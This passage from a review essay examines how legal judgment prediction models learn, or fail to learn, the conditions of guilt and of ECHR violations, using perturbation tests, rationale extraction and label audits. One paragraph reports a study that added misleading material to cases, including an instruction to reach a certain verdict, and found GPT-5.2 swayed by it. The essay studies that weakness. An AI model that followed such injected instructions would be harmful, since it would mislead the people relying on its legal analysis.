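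They did the same for thieves who use violence, which makes the crime robbery, and for fatal traffic accidents away from public roads, which count as negligent homicide. The table shows the share of altered cases where each model still predicted the original charge, so lower is better.

| Added fact | TopJudge | FewShot | BiLSTM | BERT | Lawformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure: armed with a knife | 45.5% | 91.0% | 83.0% | 14.5% | 48.0% |
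| Seizure: armed with a baton | 73.5% | 93.5% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| Theft: hurt pursuers with a switchblade | 36.0% | 83.5% | 47.0% | 26.0% | 33.5% |
| Theft: sprayed guards with pepper | 63.5% | 87.5% | 77.5% | 88.0% | 59.5% |
| Accident: on a road closed for construction | 89.5% | 84.0% | 89.5% | 79.5% | 97.5% |
| Accident: on a road with a sewer under repair | 87.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% | 96.0% | 97.5% or more |

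Lawformer's exact figure in the last cell is 98.0%. It had almost entirely failed to learn that the type of road matters, even though it was the most accurate of the five models on ordinary cases.

BERT's results show how much the choice of words can matter. It changed its prediction in more than 85% of cases when the added weapon was a knife, but in only 12% when it was a baton. It had apparently learned that knives go with robbery, which is a surface fit. Someone who tested it only with knives might have concluded that it had learned the condition about weapons. The knife and baton versions act as partial controls for each other, because the added phrases are nearly the same length and differ in little except the weapon.

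FewShot did worst of the five models in three of the four robbery versions, and second worst, ahead of BERT, in the fourth, even though its training included legal attributes chosen to separate similar charges. An and colleagues suggest that ten attributes are too few for more than 200 charges, and none of the ten concerned the type of road.

These figures may understate the failures, since a model that dropped the original charge did not necessarily choose the correct new one. On the other hand, some of the edits are legally debatable. For instance, a road may still be open to traffic while workers repair a sewer. But the models did about as badly when the road was closed.

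### Deleting an element

In the third test, An and colleagues deleted every sentence about one element from the 685 labelled cases. Under the four elements theory, the remaining text no longer supports a conviction, so a model consistent with the presumption of innocence should predict an acquittal. This table gives the share of cases where the prediction stayed the same.

| Element deleted | TopJudge | FewShot | BiLSTM | BERT | Lawformer |
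|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 77.2% | 82.6% | 84.4% | 92.0% | 92.4% |
| Mental state | 66.6% | 75.3% | 77.7% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Object | 64.4% | 74.0% | 69.3% | 82.6% | 84.1% |
| Conduct | 57.4% | 61.9% | 57.2% | 70.4% | 71.2% |

Every model still predicted its original charge in most cases after all sentences about the defendant's conduct were deleted. BERT and Lawformer, the two most accurate models, did so most often. Deleting an element somewhat raised the probability Lawformer gave to innocence, but not enough for it to predict acquittal. Unless the deleted element was conduct, Lawformer usually still gave the original charge a probability above 80%.

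Deleting the sentences about conduct had the largest effect, perhaps partly because this removed the most text. The annotators linked about 3.3 sentences per case to conduct and 1.2 to the subject.

Deleting a fact is also a doubtful way to create an innocent defendant. If a description leaves out the defendant's age, most readers would assume that he is an adult. An and colleagues can reply that a court may not assume what the prosecution has to prove. This is a reasonable standard for a judge, but a model that fails it might still acquit the bus passenger, whose innocence the text states. The rewriting test avoids this problem because it adds a fact instead of removing one.

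### How far the lack of acquittals explains the results

The training data are a likely cause. If every case ends in a conviction, all four elements are always present, and a model only has to identify which crime occurred. An element that nearly all crimes share, such as a defendant old enough to be responsible, does not help distinguish one crime from another. The deletion results fit this explanation, since removing the subject had the least effect in all five models and removing the conduct, which differs most between charges, had the greatest.

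The added innocent cases could hardly have changed this. More than 200 charges with four elements each give over 800 ways to fail exactly one element of one charge. The 231 innocent training cases could cover less than a third of these, even if no two were alike.

But a lack of acquittals cannot explain the results of the rewriting test. Both the original and the new charge in each pair appeared in the training data, and the models still failed to switch to the new charge. The data may have had too few cases of another kind, such as robberies with batons.

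In *Beyond Guilt*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation more directly by having a language model rewrite convictions so that the defendants were innocent. Illegal logging, for example, requires at least 10 cubic metres of timber, so in the rewritten case the defendant felled only three. Other defendants acted in self-defence, or were too young or too ill to be responsible. Human annotators checked samples and corrected mistakes.

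Zhang and colleagues tested language models on a mixture of convictions and rewritten cases. DISC-LawLLM, a Chinese legal model whose training had included 27,000 examples of judgment prediction, chose the right charge for 61% of guilty defendants and acquitted none of the innocent ones. Qwen2-7B, a small general model from 2024, decided 30% of the test cases correctly before further training and 83% after training on 1,120 cases, half of them with innocent defendants. Its accuracy rose to 87% when the researchers trained it to answer separate questions about the offence, any justification and the defendant's responsibility.

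A few hundred innocent cases therefore removed most of the problem, at least on test cases made the same way. In *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Jeong and Lee (2026) tested Zhang and colleagues' trained model on other material, including 3,412 real judgments from South Korea.

| Test cases | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
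|---|---|---|
| Rewritten cases from the same collection as the training data | 9.3% | 27.1% |
| Rewritten cases from another Chinese collection | 47.6% | 2.4% |
| Real Korean judgments | 82.9% | 50.1% |

The model predicted conviction for 83% of the innocent defendants in the Korean judgments but only 50% of the guilty ones, which is worse than chance. Jeong and Lee argue that the model had learned to treat artificial cues in the rewritten cases as signs of innocence. This probably explains part of the result. But the model also predicted conviction for nearly half of the innocent defendants in the second collection, which was rewritten by the same procedure, so it seems to have depended on other features of its training cases too, such as their length or style. The Korean test also changed the country and its law, so it does not isolate the effect of using real acquittals.

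Real acquittals are also difficult because, as Jeong and Lee point out, the facts in criminal judgments usually follow the prosecution's account, whatever the verdict. If the court acquitted because it doubted a witness, and the description of the facts does not mention that doubt, no reader could predict the acquittal from the text.

Jeong and Lee propose a remedy that requires no training, in which one copy of a language model acts as judge and another argues for the defence at each step. With Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced wrongful convictions on the Korean cases to 17%, but the system acquitted 31% of guilty defendants. Jeong and Lee acknowledge that the defence lawyer mainly makes acquittal more likely and does not improve the reasoning. With GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, the system still convicted about 60% of innocent defendants.

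The lack of innocent cases is therefore enough to explain why the 2022 models hardly ever acquitted. Adding such cases to the training data teaches a model to treat acquittal as a possible outcome, but Zhang and colleagues' model had not learned the conditions of guilt in a way that carried over to cases from new sources.

### Inferring a rule from cases in the prompt

A user can also put decided cases in a large language model's prompt, without changing its weights, and ask it to state the rule in words instead of inferring the rule from its predictions. In *Legal Rule Induction*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave models sets of five to ten Chinese cases that cited the same provisions, with the citations removed. Legal researchers had written down the rules behind 216 such sets. Some of these rules came from statutes, and others were unwritten patterns in how courts decide.

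| Model and method | Statutory rules found | Unwritten rules found | Proposed rules that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single request | 55.6% | 27.8% | 71.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, single request | 74.7% | 43.0% | 70.9% |
| o3-mini, reasoning model | 46.4% | 13.8% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with repeated checks | 88.2% | 43.7% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, with repeated checks | 84.8% | 64.8% | 57.0% |

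In the last two rows, the model checked each proposed rule against the cases and then looked for rules it had missed. It found more rules this way but also proposed more wrong ones. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

The task is easier than the one Bench-Capon set his networks, because each case includes the court's legal analysis as well as the facts and the result. The models may also have remembered the statutes from their general training. But the task is less informative in one respect. A statutory rule counted only if it applied to every case in the set, so the sets contain few cases that show what happens when one of its conditions fails. A broader rule would often fit the cases just as well, as with the missing row in the two-condition table, and Fan and colleagues report that the models overgeneralised.

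One of their examples of an unwritten pattern is that Chinese courts often give men harsher sentences than women for comparable crimes. A model that found this would have learned something true about the decisions, but not a legal condition behind them.

### Relevant and irrelevant changes with GPT-5.2

Chen and colleagues tested how well GPT-5.2, a general model from late 2025, could name the statutory provisions that applied to 8,000 short Chinese criminal cases with controlled changes. Unlike An and colleagues' models, it had not been trained specifically to predict charges, though its general training may have included Chinese statutes and judgments.

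Some edits changed an element of the offence, the defendant's mental state or an exception such as self-defence. GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 out of 1 for changing its answer when it should and 0.69 for choosing the correct provisions afterwards. Other edits added misleading material that should have made no difference, such as an inapplicable statute, an invented authority or an instruction to reach a certain verdict. GPT-5.2 kept the same list of provisions in only 6% of these cases.

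The two results are not directly comparable, because the misleading additions were deliberate attacks and the relevant edits were not. Requiring exactly the same list of provisions is also a strict test. Still, a model that changes its answer this easily will often change it after a relevant edit too, so the score of 0.74 alone is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 applied the right conditions. The score for correct provisions is more informative.

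Chen and colleagues improved the results by translating statutes into logical constraints. In their system, GPT-5.2 extracts the facts and proposes provisions, and a separate program checks whether each provision's conditions hold. The score for correct provisions rose to 0.77, and the list stayed the same after 26% of the misleading additions. On groups of similar provisions, the system found exactly the right ones in 89% of cases where any applied, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 alone. The system's conditions come from the statutes, so its success does not show that a model can learn them from outcomes.

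### Applying a rule stated in words

Researchers can also give a model the rule itself, and they often invent the rule so that the model cannot have memorised how it applies. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that a version of GPT-3 had trouble even with simple invented statutes. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses 225 scenarios, based on either British immigration law or an invented statute for certifying spacecraft. It found that the failures of recent models occurred on rules with several requirements and at least two levels of exceptions, where one "unless" qualifies another.

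Steging and colleagues also state the rule in the prompt for their witness puzzles. In puzzles with a single chain of accusations, GPT-4o answered 72% correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 77%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model from 2024, got all 75 of its puzzles right.

Steging and colleagues also shuffled the order of the statements, a clearly irrelevant change, in cases where several witnesses could accuse the first one. Shuffling raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 52% to 75%. The model tended to treat the first statement as true, and in the original order that was always the statement in question. Answers also varied with the witnesses' names and the subject of their testimony.

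They gave o1-preview 262 of these puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got wrong, and it answered 91.6% correctly. The published scores imply that the right answer was "yes" in only 12 of them, so always answering "no" would have scored 95%. Unlike that strategy, o1-preview got all 12 right. Its 22 mistakes were all cases in which it wrongly treated a witness as credible.

Later models have done much better, at least on one realistic dispute. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5, released in 2025, a case that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had earlier given to 61 American federal judges. A passenger has suffered $750,000 of non-economic harm, such as pain, in a car accident. Kansas law caps damages for such harm at $250,000 and Nebraska law does not, so the court must decide which law applies. A Wyoming court must use the law of the state where the accident happened, while a South Dakota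 court should, as the experimenters interpret its more flexible standard, use the law of the state where both parties live.

| Court | Accident in Kansas, both live in Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, both live in Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

This has the same XOR form as the hospital benefit's distance condition. Neither the court nor the place of the accident determines the answer by itself, so a model that ignored either would be right half the time. Posner and Saran also varied which party deserved more sympathy, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer, though sympathy should not affect the answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, gave the legally correct answer every time. Some older models without special training in reasoning did slightly worse than the judges.

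The models received the relevant statutes and precedents, along with arguments from both sides. The experiment therefore shows that they could apply a stated rule to changed facts in eight versions of a single case, but not that they could have worked out the rule from decisions.

The judges had the same documents and followed the law in only 52% of cases, although sympathy did not sway them either. Posner and Saran caution that some of the departures under South Dakota's standard may have been a legitimate use of discretion. But a coin toss would have agreed with the law half the time, so a network trained on these judges' decisions would have had almost no evidence of the rule to learn from.

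## Comparing models' grounds with lawyers' grounds

A perturbation test starts with a fact already known to be relevant. Researchers can also start with a prediction and use an extraction technique to look for the passages of the case text that produced it. They then ask lawyers whether these passages, called the extracted rationale, justify the outcome. If lawyers find nothing relevant in them, the model may have based its prediction on other grounds, or the technique may have picked out the wrong passages.

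Researchers often test this method on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The Court hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights, and its judgments set out the facts separately from the legal reasoning. Researchers give a model only the facts, and it predicts whether the Court found a violation.

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) had lawyers judge the passages behind such predictions. They found 1,573 cases without a violation and matched them with 1,573 of the 15,221 cases with one. Their classifier used LEGAL-BERT, a 2020 language model trained on legal texts. It reached an F1 score of 0.77, where guessing on a balanced set scores about 0.5.

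### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The passages extracted as a model's rationale are faithful if they contain what the prediction depended on, and plausible if they convince a human reader. Software can estimate faithfulness by deleting text and running the model again. Sufficiency measures how much of the model's confidence remains when the input is only those passages, and comprehensiveness measures how much is lost when they are removed from the full text.

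Let x be the full text, R the passages, x∖R the text without them, and 0 a text with every word masked. For each of these inputs, p is the probability that the model gives to the outcome it predicted from the full text.

```
Suff(R) = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(R))
Comp(R) = max(0, p(x) − p(x∖R))

Normalised sufficiency       = (Suff(R) − Suff(0)) / (1 − Suff(0))
Normalised comprehensiveness = Comp(R) / (1 − Suff(0))
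```

Suppose the model gives a violation a probability of 0.90 from the full text, 0.80 from the passages alone, 0.70 from the text without them, and 0.50 from the masked text. Then Suff(R) is 0.90 and Suff(0) is 0.60, so normalised sufficiency is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Comp(R) is 0.20, so normalised comprehensiveness is 0.20/0.40 = 0.50. The full text raises the probability by 0.40 over the masked text. The passages alone give three quarters of that increase, and deleting them removes half of it.

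Neither measure involves the law, so if a model predicted violations from the name of the accused state, a rationale containing only that name could score close to 1 on both.

### Ten cases before a legal expert

Namazov and colleagues compared two extraction techniques. MaRC searches for a small part of the text that preserves the prediction when kept and changes it when deleted. ISR scores words by several methods, including LIME, and for each case uses the method whose passages most affect the prediction.

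| Passages chosen by | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | F1 from passages alone | F1 without passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

MaRC scored best on both faithfulness measures. The lawyers then examined ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five about the right to a fair trial (Article 6) and five about private and family life (Article 8). One expert read the facts and marked the passages that supported a violation. A second expert, who did not know the cases, saw only the passages that the first expert, MaRC or ISR had chosen. For each set, this expert judged whether the passages supported the finding of a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that one had occurred.

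The first expert's passages passed both tests in eight of the ten cases, MaRC's in three and ISR's in one. The rest failed both, so the two tests always gave the same result.

Many of the machine-selected passages were unreadable, with fragments such as "stated that, based" and strings of broken dates. The first expert had chosen whole paragraphs or long uninterrupted parts of them. MaRC selected 5,183 tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) in 168 pieces, while the expert selected 3,959 tokens in 91 pieces.

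### Whether bad passages mean bad grounds

Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's "reasons" for predicting violations differ substantially from those of legal experts. But they say in an appendix that it is unclear whether the classifier captures legal concepts. Their evidence better supports this second, more cautious statement.

The extraction method may be at fault. MaRC scores high partly because it searches for passages that do well on much the same measures. When the classifier received only MaRC's passages, its F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.58, so it did not always keep its original prediction. Deleting passages at random also lowered F1, from 0.77 to 0.54. The classifier therefore reacts strongly to missing text, whatever the text was about, and tests based on deletion partly measure that reaction.

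The form of MaRC's and ISR's passages also counted against them. ISR could return pieces as short as five tokens, including punctuation. In the examples of what the second expert read, both methods' passages are in lower case with a placeholder for each apostrophe, while the first expert's are in normal type. Some fragments may have come from the right part of the text. One was "non-enforcement (section 74)", and a state's failure to enforce a court judgment can breach Article 6. But under the guidelines, the expert had to take the passages largely at face value and not fill in missing context in their favour. That is a fair way to test whether an explanation would help a lawyer, but it may understate the relevance of the text the classifier had used.

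Ten cases are enough to suggest that the human passages were better. In seven cases, the second expert accepted the first expert's passages but not ISR's, and the reverse never happened. If both sources were equally good, a split this one-sided would occur once in 64 times. The split with MaRC was five to nil, which would occur once in 16 times. MaRC did better than ISR in only two cases, so the difference between the techniques could easily be chance.

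Readable passages reduce these problems but do not remove the mismatch. In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) had earlier trained networks to select about 30% of a case's paragraphs and make predictions from those alone. The networks predicted which articles the applicant had invoked, which is easier than predicting how the Court decided. The probability that the best network assigned to the correct articles fell by 0.04 on average when it used only the selected paragraphs, and by 0.20 when it used only the others.

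A legal expert marked the relevant paragraphs in 50 of these cases. These included about 54% of the best network's top-ranked paragraphs, compared with 35% of paragraphs chosen at random. The networks tended to treat any mention of health problems or medical examinations as support for a complaint of torture or ill-treatment, even without concrete evidence. But some of the mismatch may be harmless, because the expert had marked every relevant paragraph and found on review that a few of them could be enough to justify an allegation.

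A perturbation test on Namazov and colleagues' classifier could show what it relies on. Suppose a violation depended on nine years of court delays. A researcher could shorten the delays to nine months throughout the facts and compare the prediction with the one for a control paraphrase. She could separately change legally irrelevant details in the extracted passages, such as the date someone bought a flat. If the prediction changed with the delays but not with the other details, the classifier would have had good grounds that the techniques failed to extract. If it changed only with the irrelevant details, the problem would lie in the classifier.

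The extraction techniques need to be tested on a network whose rationale is known. For example, one could write the invented Article 6 cases of Steging and colleagues as text, train a network until it passed every dedicated test, and check whether MaRC found the sentences that decided each case.

### Wrong labels and misleading cues

A network cannot learn the Convention's conditions from outcome labels that don't record whether those conditions were met. Namazov and colleagues checked a collection of the Court's cases that other researchers had published in 2019. Its training set had 3,549 cases labelled "no violation", but the Court had examined the complaint and found no violation in only 652 of them.

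Another 2,636 were wholly or partly inadmissible. When an application is inadmissible, for example because it arrived too late or the applicant had not first tried the national courts, the Court does not decide whether there was a violation. The remaining 261 were apparently violations that the labelling program missed because their conclusions lacked the keywords it searched for. A judgment might award compensation, which implies a violation, without using the expected words. A collection from 2021 had far fewer such errors, with 726 of its 762 "no violation" labels correct.

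These mistakes are systematic. A late application may describe a real breach of the right to a fair trial, so labelling it "no violation" trains a network to disregard the facts that make up the breach. A network that identified inadmissible cases and predicted a violation in all the others would have matched the labels of about 87% of the roughly 7,000 training cases, without any test of whether anyone's rights had been breached.

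Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) found in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, with the help of an expert on the Court, that inadmissible cases were also easy to recognise. The facts in these cases almost always begin with a standard sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In other judgments, this information comes in an earlier section that the collection leaves out. That section contains the first numbered paragraphs, so the facts start at a higher number. A network could therefore identify an inadmissible case by the word "represented" or by low paragraph numbers.

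Santosh and colleagues trained a network that scored about 81 out of 100 on ordinary test cases but only 51 when they removed the paragraph numbers. They also found that adding "represented" to the facts of a case with a violation reversed the predictions of trained networks. This intervention confirmed that the networks relied on a legally irrelevant word. The 2026 study lacks this kind of evidence. Namazov and colleagues left inadmissible cases out of their own collection, so their classifier could not use this shortcut.

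To remove such cues, Santosh and colleagues first trained simple decision trees to find the words that best predicted the outcome. The expert then separated the misleading words from the legally relevant ones. Finally, the researchers trained the network alongside classifiers meant to predict the misleading words, the accused state and the length of the text from the network's internal activity. The training rewarded the network for predicting outcomes and penalised it when these classifiers succeeded.

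The corrected network scored 82, almost the same as before, but its grounds were slightly closer to the expert's. Of the paragraphs that most influenced its predictions, 34% were among those the expert had marked, compared with 30% for the original network and 28% for random choice. The other tasks showed similar small gains, and agreement stayed below 50% in all of them. The method can remove only the cues that an expert notices, and Santosh and colleagues suspect that the network came to rely on other cues instead.

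Labels can also merge different reasons for a negative outcome. When a model predicts which articles a state violated, the usual format gives the same label to an article that the applicant never invoked and one that the Court examined and found the state had not violated. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) criticises the field's focus on positive outcomes and sets models the task of predicting negative ones too. Santosh and colleagues gave a network the list of invoked articles and measured an average F1 of 68 across articles, which fell to 59 when they counted only articles that the applicant had invoked. The lower score better reflects whether the network can distinguish a violation from an unsuccessful complaint.

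Even a correct label may depend on which judges decided the case. Seven judges hear most cases, and a few go on to the 17-judge Grand Chamber, which can reach a different result. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, compared nine ways of treating the outcomes of Article 6 cases that the Grand Chamber had not decided. Networks trained on those outcomes as recorded had an average MCC of 14 on later cases of the same kind and −5 on Grand Chamber cases. Networks trained only on Grand Chamber decisions scored 0 and 19, respectively. With only 34 Grand Chamber test cases, these scores are a poor guide to which treatment is best. But all of them are far below the scores on the invented Article 6 cases, where networks received the relevant factors directly.

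### Facts written after the decision

Court staff draft the facts while a case is in progress but, as Santosh and colleagues point out, finalise them only after the judges have decided. The choice of facts may therefore reflect the outcome. Staff may emphasise the national authorities' failures when the court finds a violation, and their efforts when it finds none. A network could predict the result from this emphasis without applying any legal condition.

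This also weakens the evidence from passages that lawyers approve of. If the Court wrote the facts to support its conclusion, a passage that reveals the conclusion will often look like a good legal ground. A lawyer might accept a passage about repeated delays even though the network was responding to the Court's critical tone.

*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2022) distinguishes between forecasting an outcome and sorting finished judgments by outcome. A true forecast needs a text written before the decision. In *Legal Judgment Prediction* (2023), Medvedeva and McBride surveyed more than 150 papers that set out to predict court decisions and found that only about 7% did so. Santosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which forecasting proved harder than sorting, as one would expect if finished judgments reveal part of the outcome.

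A researcher could repeat the expert comparison with documents written before the decision, such as the original applications. But these documents are one-sided, and the judges may later reject some of their factual claims.

### Comparing written reasons

Newer language models can explain a prediction in full sentences, so lawyers no longer have to judge fragments. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, to predict and explain recent decisions on freedom of expression. Three senior law students compared its explanations with the Court's reasoning in 22 cases.

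In its four-step test, the Court asks whether the state interfered with expression, whether the law allowed this, whether the aim was legitimate, and whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society. GPT-5.4 covered 96% of the steps without guidance and nearly all of them when the prompt listed them. The students' average rating for thoroughness rose from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5 with the list, but the model's accuracy in predicting outcomes fell from 82% to 77%, the same as always predicting a violation.

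Explanations of correct and incorrect predictions received almost the same ratings, 4.27 and 4.20. Raina and colleagues infer that the quality of the reasoning is a poor guide to whether the prediction is right. But the study included only five cases in which the Court found no violation, so it could have missed a moderate relationship between the two. The study is stronger evidence that a model can set out the right conditions in the right order and still predict no better than always guessing the same outcome.

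From the facts it received, GPT-5.4 cited between 81% and 86% of the paragraphs that the Court relied on, partly because it cited more paragraphs overall, about 21 per case against the Court's 13. The prompt also listed the precedents that the Court cited in its reasoning, a list that nobody would have had before the decision.

One case concerned a restriction on printouts and photocopies sent to a Turkish prisoner. The Court accepted that the restriction was lawful because the parties did not dispute this. GPT-5.4 had not received the parties' submissions, so its difference from the Court on this point reflects missing information. The Court then found the restriction proportionate because prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of copied pages. GPT-5.4 missed this practical point, and only this second difference looks like a weakness in its legal judgement.

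A written explanation may also leave out what produced the prediction. GPT-5.4 generated an average of 1,700 to 3,500 tokens of hidden reasoning per case, depending on the prompt, and Raina and colleagues warn that its stated reasons may not be the real ones. Researchers could test this as they would for a classifier, by deleting or changing the facts the model cites and asking for a new prediction.

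Larger comparisons would need many more hours from lawyers, so both teams tried using language models as evaluators instead. Namazov and colleagues found that three small open models agreed poorly with their expert. Raina and colleagues used stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but the models' ratings for thoroughness had correlations of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. The students' ratings were usually within a point of one another but agreed little more than they would by chance, so even a perfect substitute could not have matched them closely.
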